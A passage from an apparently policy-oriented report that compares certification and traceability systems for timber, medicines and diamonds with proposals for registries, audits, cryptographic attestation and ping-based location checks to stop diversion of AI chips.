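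The mill could also exaggerate how much of each log becomes boards. If it reports 60% when the true figure is 50%, then for every 100 cubic metres of certified logs it gains credit for ten cubic metres of certified boards that it never produced. Small exaggerations compound along a supply chain. If five processors in a row each inflate their output by 10%, the last one sells 61% more certified wood than the forest provided.

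FSC compares buyers' and sellers' records, which it calls "transaction verification", but only for supply chains it selects as risky. It once planned to have certified companies confirm their sales on a shared online platform, but dropped the requirement after many of them objected. The Kimberley Process does better on this point because its participants publish trade figures that anyone can compare. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total amount of falsely certified wood, because the data that would show it come from the companies themselves.

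Wood keeps physical traces of its species and origin, so checks need not rely on paperwork alone. An expert with a microscope can often identify the type of tree. In *Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products exceeds U.S. forensic wood science capacity*, Wiedenhoeft and colleagues (2019) examined 73 products from major American retailers this way and found at least one false claim about 45 of them, or 62%. Most of these claims concerned what the wood was, so the result is limited evidence about certification in particular.

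To find out where a tree grew, laboratories measure isotopes, heavier and lighter forms of the same element whose proportions in wood vary with local rainfall and soil, and compare the results with samples from known forests. Testing became urgent after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when sanctions gave sellers a reason to relabel Russian birch. World Forest ID, a non-profit that collects reference samples, tested birch products from the British market and found that the wood in nearly half of them had not grown where the sellers claimed, though the products carried certification labels. Birch was an obvious place to look for fraud, so the share of false claims of origin for timber as a whole is probably lower.

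Mortier and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, combined isotopes with trace elements in 900 reference samples from eastern Europe. Their models could place a tree to within roughly 200 kilometres and rejected between 40% and 60% of simulated false claims. A false claim would therefore have a fair chance of passing any single test, but someone making many such claims would have a much smaller chance of passing every test. Origin is also harder to verify near a border, because 200 kilometres can easily span two countries.

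DNA can be far more precise when investigators have something to match it to. In 2021 an American jury convicted Justin Wilke of stealing bigleaf maples from a national forest in Washington State. Wilke had sold the wood to a mill, claiming it came from private land. A government geneticist matched it to the stumps of three poached trees, with a negligible chance of coincidence. Testing every plank this way would be impractical, because investigators would first have to find and sample the stumps.

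### Medicines: a number on every pack

Since February 2019, most prescription medicines in the EU have had to carry a square barcode and a seal that shows tampering. The barcode holds the product number, the batch, the expiry date and a random serial number. The manufacturer uploads these details to a European hub, which passes them to a database in each country where the medicine may be sold.

Wholesalers scan packs mainly in riskier cases, such as when a customer returns a pack or the supplier is neither the manufacturer nor one of its appointed distributors. The important scan happens when a pharmacist or hospital dispenses the medicine. If the database lists the serial number as active, the pharmacist may hand over the pack, and the database marks the number as used.

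This catches two kinds of forgery. If a counterfeiter invents a serial number, the database almost certainly won't contain it, because EU rules require the chance of guessing a valid number to be below one in ten thousand. If the counterfeiter copies a real number onto a thousand packs, the first may pass, but the second will trigger an alert because its number has already been used. The alert doesn't show which pack is fake, and if a counterfeit reaches a pharmacy before the genuine pack, the genuine one will fail.

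In October 2023, the European Medicines Agency warned that wholesalers in the EU and Britain had found fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic in packs with German labels. The packs carried serial numbers from genuine Ozempic, but when wholesalers scanned the packs, the system showed those numbers as inactive. The agency had no evidence that any legal pharmacy had dispensed the fakes.

Under the American system, set up by the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each pack also has its own serial number, but there is no central database. Instead, each seller must give the next buyer an electronic record of the sale, and every company keeps its own records for six years. When somebody suspects a pack, investigators can trace it back through its previous holders, and the manufacturer must say whether the serial number is genuine. This is closer to a chain of custody than the European system,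 which mainly records the start and end of a pack's journey.

But American pharmacists don't have to check each pack as they dispense it, so copied numbers are easier to miss. In December 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it had seized thousands of units of counterfeit Ozempic inside the legitimate supply chain. It told pharmacies and patients to look out for one lot number and one serial number, and a European pharmacy's scanner would have rejected every box with that serial number after the first.

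Both systems were slow and expensive to build. Fitting a single packaging line with printers, cameras and software typically costs hundreds of thousands of euros, and a large manufacturer may have dozens of lines. EU law also makes manufacturers pay for the shared databases. The first compulsory scans came eight years after the EU directive, and Italy and Greece had until 2025 because they already ran their own systems. The American law set a ten-year timetable, after which the FDA granted a series of exemptions. The exemption for the smallest pharmacies was due to run until 27 November 2026.

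Some fakes still reach patients, and neither system can do much about those sold on illegal websites, where nobody scans anything. In the first years of the European system, most alerts were false alarms caused by late uploads, badly configured scanners or pharmacists scanning a pack twice. Staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore them.

A genuine container can also hold the wrong medicine. In January 2022 the drug maker Gilead said it had identified 85,247 bottles of fake or tampered HIV medicine, worth about $250 million, which American distributors had sold over two years. Some were real Gilead bottles refilled with other pills, including an antipsychotic. The sellers had forged papers tracing the bottles back to Gilead.

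A deeper difference between medicines and chips is that patients and pharmacists don't want fake pills, so they have every reason to cooperate with the check. A laboratory in Shenzhen that buys a smuggled H100 knows what it is getting and will not scan it. A database of serial numbers would therefore be most useful to buyers trying to avoid illicit goods, like the operator with the forty used servers. It would be less useful for finding chips that had already gone to willing buyers, unless somebody also asked lawful owners to prove from time to time that they still had theirs.

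### How an AI chip compares

| | Diamonds | 3T ore | Timber | Medicines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be identified | A sealed parcel | A tagged bag | A delivery on paper; species and rough origin in a laboratory | Each pack | Each chip |
| How many producers | Tens of thousands of small pits, plus large mines | Many small mines, few smelters | Many forests and mills | Many licensed manufacturers | A handful of firms |
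| Can it be blended? | Yes | Yes, and smelting removes all trace | Yes, and the rules allow it | No, but packs can be refilled | No, but boards can move between servers |
| Who pays for checks | Governments issue certificates; traders largely check themselves | Mostly the industry | The company under audit | Manufacturers fund the databases; public regulators inspect | Open to choice |

An AI chip is easier to identify reliably than any of the other goods. A diamond certificate describes a parcel and an ore tag describes a bag, so a dishonest trader can change the contents. A medicine's code is on the packaging. A chip maker can, with some care, build a unique number into the chip itself, where it is hard to remove. The expense should not be an obstacle, since a packet of tablets that sells for a few euros can carry a unique code and an AI processor sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

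Few companies make these chips, so it is easy to start a record for each one. But checks at the chip factory are less useful for catching diversion than checks at a smelter, because chips go missing after they leave the factory with a clean history. Most mineral smuggling happens before ore reaches the smelter, so a good audit there could still catch illicit ore.

Blending is much less of a problem for chips, because each chip remains a separate object with its own number even when a warehouse holds both lawful and smuggled ones. An auditor therefore doesn't need mass balance or estimates of how much a mine or a log could yield. The auditor can count the chips and read their numbers, provided that the check covers the chips themselves and not only the server's case.

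Chips have no natural advantage in **how auditors are paid**, and for now they are worse placed than medicines. A pharmacist who scans a pack gains little by letting a fake through, and a public inspector can check the pharmacist. A timber auditor who finds fraud may lose the client. An auditor working for a chip reseller would have the same reason to overlook fraud, with much more money at stake in each sale. A government could avoid this by choosing the auditors and paying them from a fee on every chip, so that no reseller could dismiss an auditor for finding that chips were missing. The auditors would also have to share their figures, or a reseller could show the same forty servers to two of them, as a mine can sell the same ten tonnes to three smelters.

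## The case for a chip registry checked by auditors

With a shared registry, a reseller could no longer show the same servers to two auditors, because each chip's number would appear under only one holder at a time. Supporters think AI chips suit a registry unusually well because so few firms make them. Convergence Analysis, a research group, put Nvidia's and AMD's combined share of the high-end AI chip market at more than 95%, so a government could register nearly every new chip of this kind by working with two or three companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a minimal registry could run on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Smugglers would struggle to evade the registry by making their own unregistered chips, which Sastry and colleagues call "ghost chips", because advanced chips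 are so difficult to manufacture.

Auditors wouldn't have to find every missing chip. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together, so anyone using smuggled chips would have to divert many of them, and Belfield expects random audits to catch that. The argument weakens, as Belfield accepts, if developers can spread training over many small sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers scattered across continents, though these models are small by frontier standards. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, say that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional computing power. A registry would therefore work better against a large AI laboratory than against a small weapons team.

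### From the factory to the shredder

Suppose a registry exists and a packaging plant in Taiwan finishes a chip. The plant enters the chip's number in the registry, and Nvidia confirms it. The foundry separately reports how many good chips it sent to the plant. If the foundry sent 100,000 and the plant registered 97,000, the plant has to account for the other 3,000, perhaps by presenting the ones it spoiled.

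At each sale, the seller gives the registry the details that the export rules depend on, and the buyer confirms receipt of the chip. Without this confirmation, a seller who had smuggled a chip could record a false sale to a stranger and no longer have to account for the chip.

An operator considering forty used servers from a reseller would look up their 320 chip numbers in the registry. The registry would only need to show whether the reseller is the current holder, so it could keep earlier owners' names private. If 24 of the chips were still registered to a data centre in Malaysia that had never reported a sale, the operator could refuse the deal. The lookup would take minutes, but the operator would still have to check that the numbers matched the chips in the boxes.

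When a chip fails, the owner returns it to the maker, which closes the old entry and opens one for the replacement. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would report about 45 failures a year. Reporting 400 would look suspicious, but the owner could probably hide a dozen thefts among the real failures.

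A recycler or auditor should see a chip before the registry records it as destroyed. If the registry accepted the owner's word, the easiest way to hide a smuggled chip would be to falsely report that it had been destroyed.

The registry would have no record of chips sold before it opened. Owners could enrol them, but the first entry would show only who held the chip on the day of enrolment. A smuggler outside China could use enrolment to give an illicit chip a record that looks legitimate, much as dealers have obtained first certificates for smuggled diamonds.

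The registry would also record who owns chips but not who uses them. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia never takes possession of them, so the registry would show no transfer. Data centres could log what their chips are doing, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that someone could disguise one large job as several small ones.

CNAS's proposed notification rule could be less burdensome than a full registry. Its researchers especially recommended that companies report, within a month, transactions that move more than 100 controlled items to a foreign location or owner, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). That threshold would spare small buyers the paperwork. But if each item were an eight-chip server, a smuggler could move 800 chips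 at a time without reporting anything.

### Who answers for a missing chip

Suppose an auditor finds that 80 chips have vanished from the Malaysian data centre. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under present US law, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells the chips, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. A seller who sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country, but American investigators may need a foreign government's help to see their records.

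Belfield would make the latest holder on record responsible for the chips. The Malaysian operator would have to produce the 80 chips or show that a buyer had confirmed receiving them, or else face a penalty. This would give every holder a good reason to get the next one to confirm receipt.

The rule works badly against a shell company with no assets and a director who has left the country. A refundable deposit on each chip would help, since the authority would already have the money.

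Sales between two foreign companies are harder to cover. Convergence Analysis found precedents for making American firms report transfers of military goods, but none for enforcing such reporting on transfers between two foreign organisations. The United States could threaten to cut off firms that refuse to report, including from future chips, but Convergence Analysis expects allies to object strongly to such a wide extension of American power.

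### The nuclear comparison

Ansari compares a chip registry to nuclear material accounting. A uranium plant starts with a measured stock, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves and compares the result with what is there. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the records and the material. A data centre could do the same with its chips. If it began the year with 10,000 chips, bought 2,000, sold 500 and scrapped 45, it should have 11,455.

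Chips are easier to account for than uranium in some ways. An auditor can count chips one by one, whereas uranium often comes as powder or gas, so measurement errors keep a plant's books from balancing exactly. The chip supply chain is also narrower. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a registry could eventually drop old ones.

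The comparison with nuclear inspections fails because those inspections rest on consent. Some 191 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. China has made no such bargain over chips, and American auditors can't inspect a laboratory in Shenzhen. Belfield proposes a bargain in which only countries that accept an international agency's checks would receive advanced chips. Countries left out might call this unfair, as critics call the nuclear treaty.

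Auditors would also lack one of the IAEA's best tools. Its inspectors can find traces of undeclared nuclear material, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. A smuggled chip leaves no such traces, although a large data centre draws a lot of power and gives off heat.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. Auditors who visited only registered data centres would miss a hidden one for the same reason. But Iraq could work on uranium that inspectors had never counted, whereas nearly all the advanced Nvidia chips in a hidden data centre would have started in the registry. An auditor who visited their last registered holder would find them missing. The registry would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

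### Private auditors

BIS already sends officials abroad for end-use checks, in which they visit a buyer to see whether the goods are there. It makes about 1,500 checks a year across all controlled goods and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, give these figures as a reason to bring in private firms.

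Weaknesses in the existing checks are another reason for an audited registry. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officers could not complete 94 of the 676 checks, for reasons such as an uncooperative buyer or a business they couldn't find. Staff relied heavily on manual searches and spreadsheets to choose which shipments to check. One staff member searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back up to five years.

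Aarne and Grunewald propose requiring importers of certain goods to hire a BIS-accredited auditor, whose plan BIS would approve. BIS could make this a condition of export licences. It could also waive the licence requirement for some exports if the importer hired an auditor, which would give importers a reason to welcome the scheme. Possible auditors include the big accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, and manufacturers.

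The auditor's basic job would be to visit randomly chosen data centres, count the servers and examine a few closely. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS staff could start the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. BIS had no system for accrediting such auditors when Avellar and Grunewald published their paper in September 2026.

### Seventy inspections a month

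Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give auditors a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted, if they visit larger sites more often.

At that rate, auditors make 420 visits in six months. Suppose they pick sites at random, sometimes returning to the same one, and each visit covers a fraction f of the million chips. The chance that all 420 visits miss a given chip is (1 − f)^420. For this to fall to 5%, f must be about 0.0071, so each visit has to cover about 7,100 chips on average.

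That is easy if the chips sit in 140 data centres of equal size, and much harder if many of them sit in small ones:

| How a million chips are spread | Chance that 420 random visits reach a given chip's site | Visits a month needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 140 sites of about 7,100 chips | 95% | 70 |
| 400 sites of 2,500 | 65% | 200 |
| 1,000 sites of 1,000 | 34% | 500 |
| 12 sites of 50,000 and 400 of 1,000, visited in proportion to size | 74% | 350 |

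In the last row, a visit covers 3% of the chips on average, well above the 0.7% needed, but the result still falls short. The 12 big sites receive about 21 visits each, far more than they need, while two-thirds of the small sites receive none. Visiting larger sites more often helps, since ignoring size would lower the result to 64%. But auditors could reach 97% of the chips by visiting each big site four times and using the other 372 visits on different small sites. However, a small operator that had just been visited would then know that another visit was unlikely for months.

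An estimate of 70 a month is fair if most chips are at sites with several thousand each, or if auditors plan their visits carefully. It is too low for random visits to the small operators that are likely to buy used servers.

The estimate also assumes that an auditor who reaches the right site will notice that the chip is missing. A site with 7,100 chips has nearly 900 eight-chip servers. An auditor can count that many servers but can't test them all, and in a 2026 case US prosecutors allege that smugglers set out dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. An auditor who powered up 20 servers at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one dummy if a tenth of the servers were dummies, but only a 19% chance if 1% were. The method is therefore much better at catching large thefts, which matter most for training frontier models.

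Cost is a weak objection to inspections, at least for chips that sell for about $50,000 each. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that inspections would cost $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. This implies about $3,000 a visit, which looks low for a trip that may involve flights and a day of testing. But even at $30,000 a visit and 500 visits a month, inspections would cost $180 million a year for a million chips, or $180 a chip.

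With a registry, auditors could make some checks without travelling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick chip numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an operator had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, 29 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the operator had 2,000 chips or 200,000. If it had sold 1%, BIS would need about 300 requests for the same chance. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a chip with a swapped serial number.

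### Who hires the auditor

Aarne and Grunewald would have importers hire their own auditors, the arrangement that weakens timber certification. They expect competition to produce cheaper and more effective methods. Importers would like cheaper audits, but an honest importer gains little from a more thorough one, and a smuggler has good reason to avoid it. Competition could easily reward the least careful auditor. The conflict of interest would be even worse if a manufacturer audited its own customers.

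BIS could help prevent this by rejecting weak audit plans and penalising auditors that fail to carry out good ones. A large firm might also be unwilling to risk its accreditation for one client. But an auditor could follow an approved plan exactly, miss the dummy servers and face no penalty. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns against easy, scripted audits that treat all distributors alike, because a few bad actors probably account for much of the diversion.

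Even mediocre audits might improve on current practice. A Senate inquiry found that some semiconductor manufacturers don't routinely audit their distributors' compliance with export controls, according to Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025).

An experiment in India provides good evidence that it matters who hires the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat that had to undergo pollution audits. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

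BIS could copy this design by paying private auditors from the per-chip fee suggested earlier and rechecking one in twenty of their visits itself. At 70 visits a month per million chips, that means 42 rechecks a year for every million chips, a small addition to the 1,500 checks BIS already makes. It would have to do the rechecks more consistently than it did the checks its inspector general examined.

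### Certificates already tried

The United States has no chip registry, but BIS has tried narrower certificates for chip designs, data-centre operators and H200 sales to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) deals with chip designs. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* links the rule to the discovery that chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei, and to Chinese firms' use of shell companies and intermediary designers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the rule presumes an advanced logic chip leaving a foundry is a restricted data-centre processor unless someone shows otherwise.

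A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer has temporary "authorized" status. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes another route, in which the foundry packages the chip outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It must then declare, among other things, that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) or lacks high-bandwidth memory.

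This certifies what a chip is and who designed it, which would make a registry's first entry more reliable, but it doesn't track the chip after that. Avellar and Grunewald describe the rule's reporting duties as current, and its terms tightened on 13 April 2026. Since then, a designer has kept its temporary status for only 180 days after applying for approval, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). A designer that applied on 13 April therefore needed approval by 10 October.

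Under its Data Center Validated End User programme, BIS vets a data centre operator once and then lets it receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The operator must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. The programme certifies the operator rather than individual chips, but the logs could supply much of what a registry needs. Avellar and Grunewald treat the logging and reporting duties as still in force.

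In January 2025 BIS added a stricter national version as part of a wider set of rules, the AI Diffusion Framework. Applicants had to be able to verify that chips had not left the approved country, possibly by timing signals from the chips, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. But the framework also let firms in many countries buy up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence, and didn't limit how many firms could do so. The Commerce Department has since announced that it is rescinding the framework (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

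The H200 rule of January 2026 comes closest to independent certification of the chips themselves. Before a shipment leaves for China, a laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the licence application states. The laboratory must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It can test a sample instead of every chip, but the laboratory, not the exporter, must choose the sample.

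The test would catch an exporter that shipped a more powerful chip than it had declared, but it doesn't show where the chips go afterwards. For that, the Bureau of Industry and Security relies mainly on the exporter's certifications about the customer. The customer must screen its users to keep forbidden parties from accessing the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

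These conditions have had little time to work. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). In November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

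## The case for checking the chip itself

Smugglers can forge paperwork and set up dummy servers to fool auditors, and BIS has too few inspectors to visit most sites. Supporters of on-chip checks therefore want some of the evidence to come from the chip itself, which would prove its identity and approximate location over the internet.

According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive, and it gave companies no information about what happened to the chips after delivery.

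Supporters also think on-chip checks would help lawful buyers. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without such checks BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign customers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let many chips leak. If a data centre in Malaysia could show that its chips were still there, BIS would have less reason to limit sales to Malaysia. But lawful buyers would gain only if officials relaxed the rules once the checks worked.

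### Proving which chip it is

Attestation is a cryptographic proof by a device of its identity and state. It uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The chip uses its secret key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't work out the secret key. Attestation has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker sets a secret key inside the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it.
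2. The maker signs a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to, for example, an H100 with a particular serial number.
3. Years later, someone who wants to check the chip sends it a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key, often along with a description of the software it is running, and returns the signed reply with its certificate.

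The checker uses the maker's public key to confirm that the certificate is genuine, then uses the chip's public key to confirm that the chip signed this challenge. The challenge has to be new each time because a recording of an old reply would otherwise pass.

An operator considering forty used servers could switch them on, send 320 challenges and compare the serial numbers in the replies with a registry. A dummy server with a copied sticker would fail because it has no key. Auditors could test every server instead of a few, which would remove most of their sampling problem.

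Nvidia already builds keys of this kind into its H100s and later data-centre chips for a feature called confidential computing. Customers use it to check that a rented chip is genuine before sending it private data, so honest owners have their own reasons to want attestation to work. Nvidia isn't an independent certifier in ISO's sense, but the certificate only identifies the chip, and Nvidia has a strong incentive to get that right because it would lose sales to counterfeits.

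Attestation doesn't show how a chip reached its present owner, because a smuggled H100 can sign challenges just as a lawful one can. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that mobile phones have a similar limit. Each phone sends a unique number when it connects to the network, which refuses the phone if that number is on a list of stolen phones. But somebody has to report the theft first. A chip's identity is likewise useful only if a registry shows who should have the chip.

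Researchers are also looking for ways to identify a chip without relying on a stored key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each AI processor by its hardware characteristics. Their prototype re-identified processors with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. A large-scale system would have to tell millions of processors apart, and keep doing so as they aged.

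### Timing the reply

Attestation alone doesn't show where the chip is. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server, known as a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Without the signature, any computer in the right city could answer for the chip.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 200t km out and back, so the chip is at most 100t km away.

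Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip whose owner has declared it to be in Kuala Lumpur. The reply times in the fourth column are made up, but they allow for indirect cables and delays in network equipment:

| Where the chip really is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply | Measured reply | What the reply proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | about 310 km | 3.1 ms | 8 ms | The chip is within 800 km, so it isn't in China |
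| Shenzhen | about 2,600 km | 26 ms | 40 ms | The chip is within 4,000 km, which includes both cities |

The 8-millisecond reply is strong evidence for the owner. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fibre, and even one on Hainan, the large Chinese island closest to Singapore, would need more than 19.

The 40-millisecond reply doesn't prove smuggling, because the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Ordinary delays always make a chip look farther away than it is, so they can stop an honest owner from proving a chip's location, but they can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. The server can reduce the problem by sending several challenges and using the fastest reply. If a chip that usually answers in 8 milliseconds starts taking 40, there is good reason to investigate, although IAPS notes that a change in internet routing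 could also be responsible.

The time the chip takes to sign its reply also adds to its apparent distance. Five milliseconds of signing adds 500 km unless the checker knows how much to subtract. That would be tolerable for a chip in Kuala Lumpur checked from Singapore, because Singapore is so far from China. It would be a serious problem in Hanoi, about 130 km from the Chinese border, where a landmark would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China.

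IAPS distinguishes locating a chip from showing that it is not in a forbidden country. Locating a chip is difficult because timing methods are accurate to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the technique and the network. Showing that a chip is not in China is much easier in most places, and it is most of what export control needs. IAPS thinks designers could probably implement this check in software, without adding hardware to the chips.

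Even under good conditions, timing cannot distinguish between neighbouring buildings. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance adds roughly a third of a millisecond of delay. If a Malaysian data centre sold its chips to a forbidden buyer across town, the reply times might not change.

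Well-equipped adversaries may also find ways to defeat the checks, though IAPS expects the risk of getting caught to deter most others from trying.

### Chips that don't answer

A chip cannot reply while it is switched off, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that this includes chips in a crate on their way from Taiwan or in a warehouse in Singapore. If smugglers divert a shipment before anyone installs it, the landmark never receives a first reply, and someone has to decide how long to wait before treating the chips as missing. If the deadline is 60 days after export, investigators could start two months late.

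Chips can also be silent for innocent reasons, including repairs, power cuts and spare servers that are switched off. If 1% of a million chips were silent at any time for such reasons, BIS would have 10,000 chips to ask about, several times the number of end-use checks it makes in a year. It could reduce the number by requiring each chip to respond once a month and asking owners to explain only longer silences. It would still need people to visit sites whose owners gave poor explanations.

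Like a registry, the method can't show who is using a chip, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Kuala Lumpur would pass every check.

Other functions on the chip might eventually help with this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware that could also report how much computing power a training run used and how its chips were connected. Such reports could reveal that somebody was training a large model. But the chips' owner would still have to say which customer it was, and honest customers might object to sharing details of their work.

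### Other checks a government could start soon

Avellar and Grunewald set out a menu of checks that they think a government could introduce in about a year. Timing replies is only one of them:

| What the check covers | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is | On-site inspection | Takes a lot of labour, so best for high-risk exports |
| Where the chip is | Live or recorded video of the site | Easier to stage than a visit, including with AI-made video |
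| Where the chip is | Timed replies to landmark servers | Sees little during shipping and storage |
| Who is buying it | Automated searches of company filings for hidden links to restricted firms | Works before a sale, not as continuing surveillance |
| What it is for | Comparing the declared use with public records of the customer's business | Concerns the customer's business, not what the chip computes |

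BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor could carry out each check. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timed replies first and ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

Checks on buyers can reveal ownership ties that checks on a chip's location cannot. If a newly formed company in Malaysia orders 2,000 processors and its filings lead to a parent company in Beijing, the exporter can stop the sale before any chips ship. If the exporter misses the link, location checks will keep showing that the chips are in an approved country.

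Avellar and Grunewald describe these checks as ways to detect possible violations, which someone then has to investigate because no check proves a case on its own. They say a check can be worth having even if smugglers can evade it, provided evasion costs them enough. BIS would need more staff to act on the results. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't think that would close its resource gap.

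### What CSET found

CSET's study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of ways to locate a chip. It considers physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. In the three main forms of geolocation, a chip uses GPS satellites, reports which networks it connects to, or answers timed pings.

The researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Tavenner reports that the other methods were not secure enough and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

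GPS is far more accurate than timing a ping, but it is harder for a regulator to trust. IAPS says GPS can place a device to within 3 to 100 metres, but the device works out and reports its own position, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. With a ping, a trusted server does the measuring.

To compare the two remaining methods, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, it modelled the cost of both methods and the number of diverted chips each would be expected to find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than the other method.

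Pings would usually be cheaper than inspections. Checking each of a million chips once a day would take about 12 challenges a second, which ordinary servers could handle, and adding another 100,000 chips would cost little. An inspection programme needs more trips as chips spread to more sites. CSET also expects pings to scale better.

The simulation's 10 million scenarios are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because they can all share the same mistaken assumption. There is little field evidence on how many diverted chips would show up as missing or out of place, which is the important unknown. Still, the result would reverse only if inspections were much cheaper, or pings much less reliable, than CSET assumed in any scenario. The result supports CSET's recommendation to use pings for routine checks and send inspectors where the pings raise doubts.

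IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET called the cost "non-trivial", which suggests a larger figure. IAPS had in mind a modest system for catching smuggling with few changes to the chips, and investigators' time could easily cost more than the servers. But even a $10 million system, ten times IAPS's figure, would cost only $10 per chip if it covered a million chips.

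CSET is more cautious about the benefits. It expects location checks to give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. It also thinks the checks' weaknesses reduce their overall value, and it does not tell Congress to adopt them.

If policymakers go ahead, CSET wants them to let companies at first choose any method that meets the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could either require the best method or leave the choice open. This would avoid fixing an untested system in law, but a company that disliked tracking might choose whichever method revealed least. The four criteria would limit that somewhat, since only inspections and pings meet them for now.

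CSET's advice on responsibility may matter more for used chips. It recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be and report when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Without such a body, each sale would pass the duty to a new owner, who might ignore it or never learn of it. The body would need to be told about every lawful move, so it would keep much of the registry described in the last section.

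To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and collect the results.

### The Chip Security Act

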